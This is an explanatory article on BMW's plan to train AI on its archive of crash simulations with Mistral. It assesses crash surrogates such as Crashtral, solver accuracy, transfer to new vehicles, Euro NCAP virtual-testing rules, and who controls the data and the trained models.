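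Elrefaie and colleagues criticise the NVIDIA and General Motors study for using only 150 simulations of a single vehicle body without parts such as doors, wheels and suspension, and for not making its data public. These are fair criticisms of its results as a guide to real cars, but its comparison of ways to handle time is still useful. A later paper, *High-Fidelity Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning* (2026), measures errors in velocity and acceleration as well as position at the driver's and passenger's locations, which better tests whether a surrogate can provide any information about occupants.

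The American company Luminary Cloud trained its surrogate, SHIFT-Crash, on more than 5,000 frontal crashes of a 2010 Toyota Yaris, according to DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction*. It varied the car's shape and the material of its front rails. The company describes the model as reusable across vehicle programmes, but every version of the car kept the Yaris's arrangement of parts. Crashtral trained on eight different vehicles and was still off by 106 mm on a new one, so a model trained on one car is unlikely to transfer well without further training.

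The closest published parallel to a BMW surrogate comes from SEAT. Curtosi and colleagues trained their models on the company's own simulations of a pole impact, a type of crash that Crashtral does not cover. SEAT's vehicle models and simulation data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the results or test a rival surrogate on the same crashes. They would probably face the same limits with a BMW surrogate trained on the archive.

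A carmaker can also start with a single part. *BAT-NO* (2026) describes a surrogate model of the post between a car's front and rear doors in a side impact. Each of its three datasets had just 100 training simulations, and each simulation covered 30 milliseconds. The simulations represent the rest of the car only as three adjustable stiffnesses that hold the post in place. Modeling one part this way takes far less computation, but it cannot show how a stronger post would change the load on the floor or the roof.

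### Crashtral did not learn from BMW's archive

Mistral trained Crashtral on public vehicle models, not on BMW's archive. Dotson writes that Mistral used "petabyte-scale simulation data", which could be mistaken for BMW's petabyte, but Mistral's own simulations could have reached hundreds of terabytes. Its 55,049 runs would fill a petabyte at about 18 gigabytes each. The public Silverado model produces up to 7.4 gigabytes per run, and the largest mesh in Crashtral's pre-training has almost three times as many nodes as the Silverado.

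Mistral also presented the two projects separately in its earlier texts. On 27 May, it introduced its work on physics AI, the family of models that includes Crashtral. It named ASML, Airbus, Safran and Siemens Energy as partners, but not BMW. It also stressed that physics AI is "not an LLM [large language model] trained on simulation data". The "multimodal reasoning models" that Mistral promised BMW the next day sound much closer to a language model.

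No known source reports that BMW uses Crashtral, and Schock points out that BMW's press release makes no connection to it. BMW could try the model once Mistral releases the parameters in January 2027. At 2,000 simulations a week, BMW produces more than 100 runs in half a day, which is enough for the kind of fine-tuning that Mistral tested on the unseen pickup, so it would not need a petabyte of data. The runs would all have to be frontal crashes of the same vehicle, with node positions saved. BMW's cars would differ from Crashtral's training data in both shape and mesh size, but the published figures cover a new vehicle and a finer mesh separately.

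## Whether past simulations are a good foundation for AI

BMW's archive is probably a good source for learning how BMW's own simulations behave. It is a weaker source for learning how real cars crash, or how a car with a very different structure will crash. In its May press release, BMW calls the archive "a unique foundation" and points to its detailed information about structures and materials. Detail is not enough, though. The claim holds only if five other things are true:

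1. The archive is varied enough.
2. Its records are consistent.
3. The simulations are true to real crashes.
4. Lessons from old cars hold for new ones.
5. Someone will catch the model's errors.

### Is the archive varied enough?

Many runs in the archive must be near-copies of each other, because engineers developing a car often change one part and simulate the crash again. BMW did roughly 90,000 runs for the latest 7 Series alone.

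Survey statisticians have a formula for how little near-copies add. Suppose N runs come from several vehicles, with m runs for each, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same vehicle (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). For estimating an average over all vehicles, the archive is worth only

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 500,000 runs of 50 vehicles and a ρ of 0.5, that is about 100. Doubling the number of runs per vehicle leaves it at about 100, while each additional vehicle adds two. Training a model is not the same as estimating an average, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But for questions about cars in general, a new vehicle is likely to be worth more than another thousand runs of an old one.

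Public data has the same weakness. Elrefaie and colleagues planned 500 crashes of the Toyota Yaris, varying the thickness of 37 groups of sheet-metal parts. They scaled 27 of the groups by one factor and the other ten by another, so the crashes differ only in those two factors and the impact speed.

A model can still learn cause and effect from simulations that are nearly identical. If two runs differ only in the position of a plate, the difference between their results is the effect of moving the plate, apart from numerical scatter. Two different cars differ in thousands of ways, so comparing their results wouldn't show which difference caused an extra 15 mm of intrusion. Explaining what a change did is close to what BMW wants from its analysis model.

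Few simulations may also be enough to train a model for a narrow question. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained a surrogate on 85 simulations of a bumper beam that differed only in the thickness of its two components. Its error averaged 4.5 per cent on five further simulations. The software company PhysicsX reports a similar result for airflow around cars in *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics, Part II*. Its model loses accuracy on new designs, but its predictions of the direction of a small change remain the most accurate. PhysicsX is describing its own product, however, and buckling probably makes the direction harder to predict in a crash.

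The usefulness of BMW's near-identical simulations for training depends on which designs its engineers chose to simulate. If they changed several parts between two runs, comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of any one part. They also had little reason to keep simulating designs that had clearly failed, so the archive may contain few of the failures that are most important for a model to recognise.

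### Are the records consistent?

BMW has used at least two crash solvers, and its solver versions, material data and part names have almost certainly changed over twenty years. A model could treat these changes as differences between cars.

The effect can be large. In Elrefaie and colleagues' comparison of time steps, the peak energy absorbed by the same Yaris ranged from 152 to 181 kJ. Without the solver settings, a model could only attribute the 29 kJ difference to the car's design. In the fictional footwell example, the engineer wanted to explain a change of 5 kJ.

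Changing the solver can have a similar effect. On coarse meshes of the Yaris, the energy associated with contact between parts peaked at 18.9 kJ in OpenRadioss and 8.8 kJ in LS-DYNA.

Material data matters too. *Mask-Morph Graph U-Net* (2026), a study of surrogate models for the post between a car's front and rear doors, found that a pre-trained model could be reused effectively on a similar type of part if the simulation conditions and material assumptions were also comparable. A carmaker changes those assumptions whenever it gets better measurements of a steel.

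The archive may contain enough information to deal with much of this. Each run's input file lists the material laws and solver settings, so a model can take them as inputs and learn, for example, that a long time step inflates the energy. Software can also translate old part names into a shared set of names, much as CrashSolver does for its three vehicles. BMW would have to do this for every model series, which is tedious but feasible. Two runs from the same week usually share settings, so comparing them avoids most of the problem.

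The reasons for design decisions are harder to recover. Suppose a rail became 0.2 mm thicker between two runs. A physical test may have revealed a crack, or the supplier may have stopped making the thinner sheet. The simulation files show the change and its effect, which is enough to train a surrogate. An analysis model meant to advise engineers also needs the reason. Without it, the model could learn that engineers thicken this rail whenever the footwell moves, even if they did so only because the thinner sheet was no longer available.

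### Are the simulations true to real crashes?

Elrefaie and colleagues provide a useful public check. They compared simulations of the Yaris with published results from two physical tests in which the car hit a rigid wall at 56 km/h:

| | Peak force on the wall | Duration of the force |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | about 550 kN | about 100 ms |
| LS-DYNA, coarse mesh | 588 kN | 78 ms |
| OpenRadioss, detailed mesh | 630 kN | 80 ms |
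| OpenRadioss, coarse mesh | 655 kN | 68 ms |

The detailed OpenRadioss simulation overestimated the peak force by about 14.6 per cent and underestimated its duration by about 19.6 per cent. The peak force it predicted was 7.2 per cent higher than LS-DYNA's.

These percentages are approximate, because the physical figures are round numbers and the duration depends on when one starts and stops measuring. The 7.2 per cent gap is between a detailed mesh in one solver and a coarse mesh in the other. With coarse meshes in both, the gap is 11 per cent. The Yaris simulations in the published dataset use the coarse OpenRadioss model, which matches the physical tests least closely, with a peak force 19 per cent too high and a duration 32 per cent too short.

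The errors in force and duration are connected. The area under the force curve equals the momentum the car loses to the wall, which should be about the same in the simulation and the test, so a force that is too high has to end too soon. The simulated front of the car is probably somewhat too stiff, which would make the crash look harder on the occupants than it is.

BMW's simulations may well be more accurate. A carmaker can calibrate its models against its own material tests and prototypes, and Germany's motor transport authority recognised some of BMW's virtual tests only after an outside audit. But BMW has not published error figures. BMW Group says simulation was once only a rough tool for comparing designs, so the oldest runs in the archive may be unreliable for absolute values such as intrusion in millimetres.

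#### How a model inherits the solver's errors

A surrogate's error on a real crash has two parts:

prediction − real crash = (prediction − solver) + (solver − real crash).

Training on solver results reduces only the surrogate's error relative to the solver. For the detailed Yaris model, a surrogate that matched the solver exactly would predict a peak force of 630 kN, which is 80 kN too high, and training on another petabyte of the same simulations would not correct this.

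Crashtral's typical error of 7 mm also covers only the first part. Crashtral was trained on OpenRadioss simulations too, so it probably has the same kind of errors as the Yaris model.

An analysis model can inherit the solver's errors too. It may correctly report that a rail bent after 30 milliseconds in the simulation, even though the rail in the real car would not bend.

Physical tests could help correct this. BMW could train a second, smaller model to predict the gap between solver results and test results, then adjust new predictions by that gap. For example, if simulations of three earlier cars had overestimated the peak force by 12, 15 and 16 per cent, dividing the next prediction by 1.14 would remove most of the error. Mistral says physics AI can learn from measurement data as well as solver results. But a carmaker has far fewer physical tests than simulations, and a test measures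 the car at a limited number of points.

The correction also works only if the error is similar from one car to the next. In *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, Klug, Ressi and colleagues compared carmakers' simulations of dummies in two vehicles with physical sled tests. The acceleration curves for the head, chest and pelvis matched reasonably well, but the simulations greatly overestimated one measure of shin load in the first vehicle and greatly underestimated it in the second. A correction learned from the first vehicle would have made the prediction for the second worse.

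Klug and colleagues could not separate the possible causes, which include the dummy models, the legroom models and variation between physical tests. A sled test reproduces the jolt of a crash but not the crumpling of the car, so these results are evidence about dummies and seat belts rather than how metal folds. They are still relevant to AI at BMW because its earlier project with Monolith predicted the force on the shin bone.

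### Do lessons from old cars hold for new ones?

The evidence from surrogates is not encouraging. Crashtral's error on an unfamiliar pickup was 106 mm, though it fell to 17 mm after fine-tuning on 100 simulations. *Mask-Morph Graph U-Net* also found that unseen cases were hard to predict directly, especially when they differed a lot from the training cases. A model trained on all cases, including the target, was only about as accurate as one trained on the target alone.

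Research on airflow suggests that even fine-tuning doesn't always help. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) adapted pre-trained models to data that differed in vehicle shape, solver and flow conditions. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in fewer than half of the comparisons, and it made the models less accurate on their original data.

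Nerrise and colleagues reduced the second problem by continuing to train on old simulations that resembled the new ones, and using an old example only when it pushed the parameters in a direction that agreed with the new data. This lowered the error on the original data in 77 of 80 settings, without making the models less accurate on the new vehicles. BMW could use a similar method to choose which parts of its archive to train on for a new car, and might then need only a small part of the petabyte at a time.

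New materials are probably the easiest of the hard cases. If a model takes the material law as an input and has trained on many grades of steel, a new grade's properties may fall between those of two grades in the training data. An archive of steel cars has no similar examples for a material that fails in a different way, such as by cracking where steel would fold.

Large castings are harder for a model trained on simulations of pressed steel structures. One aluminium casting can replace dozens of pressed steel parts and the welds between them. Its thickness varies from place to place, and cast aluminium tends to crack sooner than sheet steel. Little of what the model had learned about broken welds and folding rails would apply.

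The battery housing in an electric car is a heavy, stiff box under the floor. It changes the load path in a crash, and engineers have to protect the battery cells as well as the cabin. When a carmaker has no deceleration curve of its own for a severe frontal crash, Euro NCAP supplies one generic curve for battery-electric cars and another for cars with combustion engines, including plug-in hybrids.

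Old simulations probably still help with a new car, because the laws of motion don't change and the car usually keeps many familiar kinds of parts. BMW runs thousands of simulations a week, so the archive would soon contain runs of the new car. An analysis model depends less on old cars than a surrogate does, because it receives the finished simulation of the new car and can compare two versions of that car. The difficulty is likely to be greatest early in a project, when engineers make the largest changes and the archive has the fewest relevant runs.

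### Will someone catch the errors?

BMW Group describes the AI as a copilot for engineers. They would presumably check its work, but some errors are much easier to catch than others.

Engineers who check only the flagged runs will not see the anomalies the model missed. In the earlier example of 2,000 runs a week, the model flagged 117 runs and missed two real problems among the other 1,883. If engineers also opened 100 of those at random, they would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of the problems. A better safeguard is to plant runs with known faults and count how many the model flags, though this measures the miss rate only for the kinds of fault that engineers plant.

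An engineer can read a confident explanation from the model without recognising that it is wrong. If the model attributes higher intrusion to a thinner panel when the plate's new position was the cause, the explanation still fits what the engineer sees in the pictures, because the panel is thinner and the intrusion is higher. Another simulation would expose the mistake, but an engineer who finds the explanation convincing may not run one.

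Engineers can at least estimate how uncertain a surrogate's predictions are. Chavare had a model predict each bumper-beam crash 50 times, with random parts of its network switched off, and used the spread of the predictions as an error band. For the point on the beam that he tracked, the bands contained the solver's result at every moment of all five test crashes. The bands averaged 13 to 15 mm wide, and displacements typically peaked at around 180 mm.

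The result is promising, but the test was very small. The bands were less useful for finding the weakest predictions. The run with the largest error had the widest band, but the most accurate run had a wider band than one with a clearly larger error. The bands also estimate only how far a prediction is from the solver's result, not from a real crash. Chavare's method does not directly apply to a written explanation, which can sound certain whether or not it is right.

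In May, Mistral wrote that physics AI does not replace solvers "in every regime" and that engineers should keep them for verification and edge cases. Keeping solvers helps only if engineers can recognise an edge case before they see the correct answer.

Physical tests are the last check, and in December Mistral called them "the final reference". They are good at showing when a car is less safe than predicted, at least in the types of crash tested. But if a model wrongly rejects a good design, nobody builds a prototype to test, so the mistake is never discovered.

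### What regulators and Euro NCAP accept

The German authority recognized conventional simulations that replace certain physical tests. BMW says it has been developing the method intensively since 2024. BMW does not mention AI predictions in its account, so the decision is not evidence that the authority would accept them.

Euro NCAP's rules are public and much more specific. Its *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires carmakers to submit their simulations at least two weeks before the matching sled tests, so they cannot adjust the simulations to fit the results. Carmakers must also keep the same vehicle model, solver version, material laws and time-step settings throughout, and an archive covering many years cannot match that consistency.

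The simulations then have to pass two comparisons with the sled tests. The first scores how closely the curves match, and each of the main sensors must score above 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. The second compares injury measurements as a share of the permitted limit:

difference = |test / limit − simulation / limit|.

The difference must be below 30 per cent of the limit when the test result is at least half the limit. For example, the limit for chest compression in an average-sized male dummy at 50 km/h is 42 mm. If the sled test gives 30 mm and the simulation 20 mm, the difference is 24 per cent of the limit, so the simulation passes this check although its value is a third too low. Klug and colleagues explain that the thresholds had to be strict enough to create trust but achievable, given the variation between physical tests and the limitations of the dummy models. They excluded the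 lower legs for now because the simulations matched the tests so poorly.

Carmakers may also predict the results of full-scale crashes from simulations or in-house tests. Euro NCAP is much stricter about these predictions, and uses one in the rating only if the official test result is within a quarter of the width of a colour band in the scoring scheme. Otherwise it uses the measured value. For the chest of the most advanced frontal dummy at 50 km/h, a quarter of a band is about 2 mm.

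Neither the virtual testing protocol nor the scoring rules for frontal crashes mention AI predictions. The protocol assumes a finite element solver. For example, it limits hourglass energy, the energy in false deformations that some simplified elements cannot resist properly. It also limits the mass that engineers add to lengthen the time step. A surrogate that predicts only movements, stresses and strains does not produce these values, so it could not meet the protocol as written.

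The rule on full-scale crashes is less restrictive. It accepts predictions based on "CAE", or computer-aided engineering, which might include a surrogate. Using one would pose little risk to the rating, because every prediction is checked against a physical crash. With an analysis model, the question of whether the rules allow it doesn't arise as long as the carmaker submits the solver's own results.

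### A test that would settle the matter

BMW could find out how useful its archive is by testing models on vehicles kept entirely out of training. The electric iX3 would be a good choice because it has the kind of battery structure that older cars lack, and BMW Group's *BMW iX3 achieves highest “five star” rating in first Euro NCAP test* (2026) shows that it has independent physical test results under the new rules. BMW would have to remove all runs of the iX3, and of any car that shares its structure, from the training data.

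The test should also include a conventional car whose predecessor is in the archive. A model that succeeds on this car but fails on the iX3 has learned patterns that hold only among similar cars. If the training data already includes the iX3, BMW could replace it in the test with a car whose development starts after training ends.

For the analysis model, three baselines matter:

- engineers working with their current software
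- a general model with the same search and query tools but no training on the archive
- the same specialised model trained on only 1 per cent of the archive, chosen to cover as many vehicles as possible

The main measure should be the share of real faults that each finds at the same number of false alarms. Distinguishing a 90 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one would take roughly 200 faults in each group. At 20 faults a week, as in the example above, BMW could collect 200 in ten weeks. To test an explanation, engineers should reverse the change that the model identifies as the cause and run the solver again. The explanation counts as correct only if the problem then disappears.

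A surrogate needs different baselines and measures. BMW could compare a model trained on its archive with Crashtral, after fine-tuning both on the same 100 runs of the new car. Intrusion, the largest errors in the crash zone, and the survival space that Curtosi and colleagues measure would be better measures than average position error. Large parts of a car hardly deform, and Elrefaie and colleagues warn that such averages can hide damage in the crash zone. The comparison should also include peak deceleration, because Nabian and colleagues found that a model can predict displacement well and acceleration badly.

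Someone outside the project should choose the crashes at random, and the teams should submit their predictions before anyone sees the solver or test results. According to Klug and colleagues, Euro NCAP is introducing random selection of validation cases for far-side impacts in 2026, and they expect it to do the same for frontal impacts by 2029.

Comparing a model trained on the full archive with one trained on 1 per cent of it would test BMW's claim most directly. If the full-archive model finds clearly more faults in the iX3, the size of the archive is a real advantage. If the two models do equally well, a competitor with a few thousand varied and well-documented runs could probably build one as good.

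## Why BMW chose a partner, and who controls the data and the models

BMW has not said why it wanted a partner for this project, or why it picked Mistral. The most likely reason is know-how, because BMW could probably have got a capable model and the chips to train it without Mistral. Mistral promises its industrial customers a lot of control over their data and models, but neither company has published the terms for BMW's archive or the models trained on it.

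### What each company brings

Decker said in May that BMW brings its engineering data and Mistral brings its ability to train models. BMW also has to supply engineers' time, because a crash engineer must judge whether the model has correctly explained why a rail bent.

BMW could have obtained a model without a contract. In March 2026 Mistral released Mistral Small 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and alter the model free of charge, according to VentureBeat. The model has 119 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion at a time.

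Chips are unlikely to be the main reason either. Suppose BMW wrote a summary of 20,000 tokens for each of 500,000 old simulations, or 10 billion tokens in all. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so one pass through the summaries with a model like Small 4 would take

6 × 6 billion × 10 billion = 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

A data-centre GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 250 hours, and a hundred of them would need about 2.5 hours. Even if reinforcement learning and failed experiments took a hundred times as much computing, a hundred GPUs would need only about ten days. A company of BMW's size can rent that many GPUs. Training a large model from scratch would take far more computing, and Mistral's computing centres would then matter.

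Expertise in training models is harder to rent. Developers have to choose the mix of data, filter out bad examples and notice early when a training run is going wrong. Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that free tools offer only generic settings, while the Forge platform contains the methods behind the company's own flagship models. She was promoting the product, but its pricing is consistent with her argument. Customers who train on their own GPUs pay Mistral a licence fee for Forge but nothing for computing. They can pay extra for help with data and for Mistral scientists to work alongside their staff.

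### Mistral for Industrial Engineering and the purchase of Emmi AI

Mistral for Industrial Engineering, the product line from the May summit, combines language and multimodal models, physics AI, training tools, workflow automation software, private computing infrastructure and expert services. Mistral describes these as a single stack that it can install wherever the customer needs it. As far as the companies have described it, BMW's crash project uses the multimodal models and the training tools, but it is not clear that it also uses the physics AI.

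Mistral's other customers show the kind of company it wants to sell to. Airbus has defence business and strict security rules, EDF runs nuclear power stations, and ASML, a Mistral shareholder, makes machines whose designs are valuable secrets. All of them have decades of confidential technical data, and mistakes in their products can be extremely expensive. In December Mistral said ten leading manufacturers had chosen it as an engineering partner in 2026, including five of Europe's ten largest industrial companies.

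Mistral's physics AI comes largely from Emmi AI, a start-up founded in Linz, Austria, with more than 30 researchers and engineers. Emmi AI (2026) announced on 19 May that Mistral was acquiring it, and Tech.eu's *Mistral acquires Austria’s Emmi AI* (2026) reported the news the same day. Mistral (2026) published its own account on 23 May, and its summit post dates the announcement to 22 May. The Next Web places Emmi in Vienna, but Emmi's statement names Linz, which is also becoming an official Mistral office.

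Mistral's purchase of Emmi probably had little to do with BMW's choice. Mistral's customer page about the BMW project is dated 21 May, two days after Emmi's announcement, so the two deals must have been under negotiation at about the same time. In addition, Emmi specialises in surrogate models, while BMW describes an analysis model. The purchase matters more for what Mistral could offer BMW later. Brandstetter, who co-founded Emmi, said in May that the start-up had already worked on car safety testing, and Mistral released Crashtral about six months later.

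### The argument for a European supplier

Mistral calls its offer "sovereign AI". It argues that German companies have built up proprietary data and process knowledge over generations, and that AI can turn this into a competitive advantage. *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* (Forsdick, 2026) reports a similar case for European manufacturers, with Siemens as the example. A company that depends on an outside supplier to use its data and process knowledge is exposed if the supplier changes its product or terms. To address this, Mistral lets customers choose where the AI runs, and it says they also need control over the model itself. Open weights provide much of that control, because a customer that has downloaded a model's weights (its trained parameters) can keep using the same version indefinitely.

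Salamanca told VentureBeat that some companies had built products on closed models, and their systems crashed when a new version gave longer answers than the old one. A carmaker has even more reason to want a stable model, because its engineers would have to measure again after every update how often the model misses a fault.

There is also a political argument for choosing a European partner. On 2 December 2026, BMW, Mistral, Airbus and five other European groups pledged to speed up AI development in Europe. Their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes the French president, Emmanuel Macron, as saying Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate. Macron sees a supplier like Mistral as a way for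 Europe to compete, as well as a way for a company to protect its files.

The usual objection is that the hardware is still American. Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to fund computing capacity, including a site with 13,800 Nvidia GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. ActuIA concludes that such sites reduce dependence on other companies' clouds but still rely on Nvidia's chips. Mistral is also developing an open model with Nvidia and training it on Nvidia's cloud. Futurum Group's *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?* reports that Microsoft, another American company, is among Mistral's backers.

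The objection is right about independence but weaker on control of data. Chips that BMW or Mistral has already bought would keep working if Nvidia stopped selling to Europe, and owning them does not require anyone to send Nvidia crash data. The more serious weakness in the sovereignty argument is that a carmaker can get many of the same benefits by running any open-weight model on its own computers, wherever the developer is based. A European supplier mainly adds nearby staff and a company subject to European law.

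It is unclear how much any of this influenced BMW. Neither its May release nor its July article mentions sovereignty or presents Mistral's nationality as an advantage.

### Four meanings of control

"Control" can refer to at least four things, and a customer can have some of them without the others. This table shows the two ends of the range for BMW:

| | BMW has control | BMW lacks control |
|---|---|---|
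| Storage | The archive and everything extracted from it stay on BMW's computers | A copy is on Mistral's servers |
| Access | BMW decides who can open each file | Mistral's staff can open any file |
| Ownership of the weights | BMW has a copy and may run, alter and keep it after the contract ends | BMW pays to use a model that Mistral keeps |
| Reuse of lessons | Mistral may not use what it learns from BMW for anyone else | Mistral may put it into products for other carmakers |

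**Storage** is the most specific part of Mistral's offer. Mistral's *Services* lists four options: Mistral's own servers in the EU, dedicated capacity that Mistral manages, the customer's private cloud, and the customer's own premises.

Moving the model to the data would be much easier for BMW than moving the data to the model. Sending a petabyte over a line that carries 10 gigabits per second takes about nine days. A model the size of Mistral Small 4 takes up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the same line could carry it in just over three minutes.

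An agreement that protects the petabyte archive also has to cover extracts from it. The 10 billion tokens of summaries in the earlier example would take up only about 40 gigabytes, but they would contain much of what a competitor would want to know. If those summaries went to a computing centre in France, BMW could still truthfully say that its archive never left Munich.

**Access** to the data depends partly on where it is stored. When customers train on their own clusters, Salamanca says, "we don't see anything of it". She does not make that promise for training on Mistral's computers. Her statement is also hard to reconcile with Mistral's practice of placing scientists in customers' teams, because correcting bad training examples usually means reading them. A customer can keep the data in place by letting those scientists view files on its own machines and forbidding them to copy anything,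 but outsiders would still be able to read it.

Mistral's marketing suggests that customers own the weights of their models, but none of its wording is a licence. Mistral tells customers on its *Services* page that "You own the result", which could mean the weights, the finished software or just the business benefit. Mistral said in its press release for Forge that companies can retain control over their models, data and intellectual property, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Forge Transforms Proprietary Knowledge Into AI Models and Agents*. Mistral's *Custom model training* offers models that the customer runs itself.

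The training method can complicate ownership further. With low-rank adaptation, BMW could own the added parameters but still need Mistral's permission to use the original model, unless that model has an open licence. Moving to another supplier might also be difficult, because at launch Forge worked only with Mistral's own models, although Salamanca said support for other open models would follow.

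**Reuse of lessons** is the least clear of the four. Mistral's promise of full control over data and intellectual property should stop it from giving BMW's files to a competitor. General lessons are harder to protect. If Mistral's scientists discovered at BMW that a model finds bent rails more reliably from pictures than from tables, they could use that at another carmaker without taking any data. Mistral has made no known public promise about such lessons. In its post about Emmi, Mistral said the purchase would speed up its research and help it in "leveraging unique industrial data", but it didn't say whose data. It may have meant data it generates itself, as it did for Crashtral.

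A complete ban on reuse might not be good for BMW. The company presumably benefits from what Mistral has learned at ASML and Airbus, and a supplier that couldn't apply what it learned on one project to the next would be a much weaker partner.

There are only hints about BMW's own arrangements. Auffray's article says BMW is developing the model "in technical collaboration" with Mistral, which suggests that BMW is in charge of the work and makes it somewhat more likely that BMW will have its own copy of the weights. It does not establish who owns the weights, and the other three questions remain open.

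Crashtral may give carmakers more certainty about who controls their data. Neil Ashton, Mistral's vice president of computational engineering, told Dotson that the engineering sector is "deeply sensitive about its IP and its data". Once Mistral releases the weights in January 2027, a carmaker will be able to run and train the model on its own computers without showing its data to an outside AI company. The carmaker would then decide how its data is stored and who can access it, but its rights over the adapted model would still depend on the licence.

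### Criticism of the thin contract details

ActuIA's main criticism of the May summit is that Mistral presented famous customers but disclosed very little about their contracts. The site argues that the partnerships make Mistral more credible, but that outsiders cannot work out what they are worth. It proposes judging them by whether they produce recurring revenue, measurable deployments and lasting examples of use. No such results from the BMW partnership are public yet.

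In Mistral's defence, companies rarely publish such contracts, and describing how BMW protects its crash data could help someone steal it. But control is Mistral's main selling point, and the companies could say who owns the weights without revealing a price or a security measure. Until they do, other manufacturers cannot use the BMW deal as evidence that Mistral's promises of control make it into the signed contract.

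ActuIA also points out that Mistral's strategy is not unique. In May 2026, the American company Anthropic announced a partnership with the Japanese industrial group Hitachi that covers about 290,000 employees. Large manufacturers can therefore choose other suppliers, which should help them insist on clear terms.

### Stellantis and Mistral's other carmakers

Mistral also works with BMW's competitors, so it matters more whether it uses what it learns from BMW in its work for other customers. One of these competitors is Stellantis, the group behind Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, whose chief engineering and technology officer praises Mistral on the *Services* page.

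Faisal reports that Stellantis is testing Crashtral against its own crash data, that Tata Motors is exploring a collaboration, and that Tata Consultancy Services is evaluating the model for industrial use. These specific details suggest that he worked from a company statement, but he does not cite one.

Neither Stellantis nor an established news outlet is known to have confirmed the test. Mistral's introduction to Crashtral refers only to "customers and partners". BFM Bourse's headline, *Stellantis : Mistral AI s'attaque à la simulation de crash automobile*, begins with the carmaker's name, but stock-market sites often file news under a listed company that it might affect. The test is still plausible, since Stellantis is already a Mistral customer.

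### What a private petabyte is worth

In Crashtral, Mistral needed only 100 simulations to remove most of the model's error on an unfamiliar pickup. BMW may have 500,000 old simulations, but if any carmaker can download a shared model and adapt it with 100 runs, that archive could be worth much less than its size suggests.

The cost of adapting the model supports this view. A hundred of BMW's most detailed runs would take 900,000 core-hours, which would cost €36,000 at an assumed €0.04 per core-hour. A new carmaker with no archive could afford that, and could start the runs as soon as it had a computer model of its first car.

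Public data is growing as well. Elrefaie and colleagues have released 825 full-vehicle crashes and more than 14,000 simulations of a bumper beam hitting a pole. PhysicsX, which sells a rival platform, argues in *Engineering in the Age of Physics AI* that accurate physics models need relatively little data as long as it is proprietary and of high quality. If that is right, a company may not need a petabyte of data, but it still needs good data of its own.

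One argument that the archive is worth more is that Crashtral covers only frontal crashes. BMW also has to protect people when a car is hit from the side or slides into a pole, and Mistral has not shown that 100 runs are enough to teach Crashtral a new type of crash. The archive also contains designs that BMW developed for production. Outsiders can rarely get such data, and the SEAT simulations that Curtosi and colleagues used are confidential too.

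Engineers' judgements are even scarcer. Crashtral can predict that a rail will bend, but it was not trained on engineers' explanations of why a bend matters or what to do about it. An analysis model needs such explanations, and no large public collection of them is known. If BMW has kept its engineers' reports alongside the simulations, a competitor could not replace them by buying computing time.

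The simulation results themselves are much easier to replace. At four cents per core-hour, 500,000 runs would cost about €4 million if each took as long as an average Crashtral run, and €180 million if each took as long as BMW's most detailed ones. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2 per cent of BMW's annual revenue. A competitor could not buy the designs that went into those runs or the conclusions that engineers drew from them, and these probably take up only a small part of the petabyte.

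The archive could also be valuable to Mistral. Crashtral benefited from training on several vehicles together, so adding dozens of BMW designs and several types of crash might well improve it. But if Mistral then released the weights, every other carmaker would benefit too. BMW therefore has good reason to keep its data out of shared models unless it gets something substantial in return, such as similar data from its competitors.
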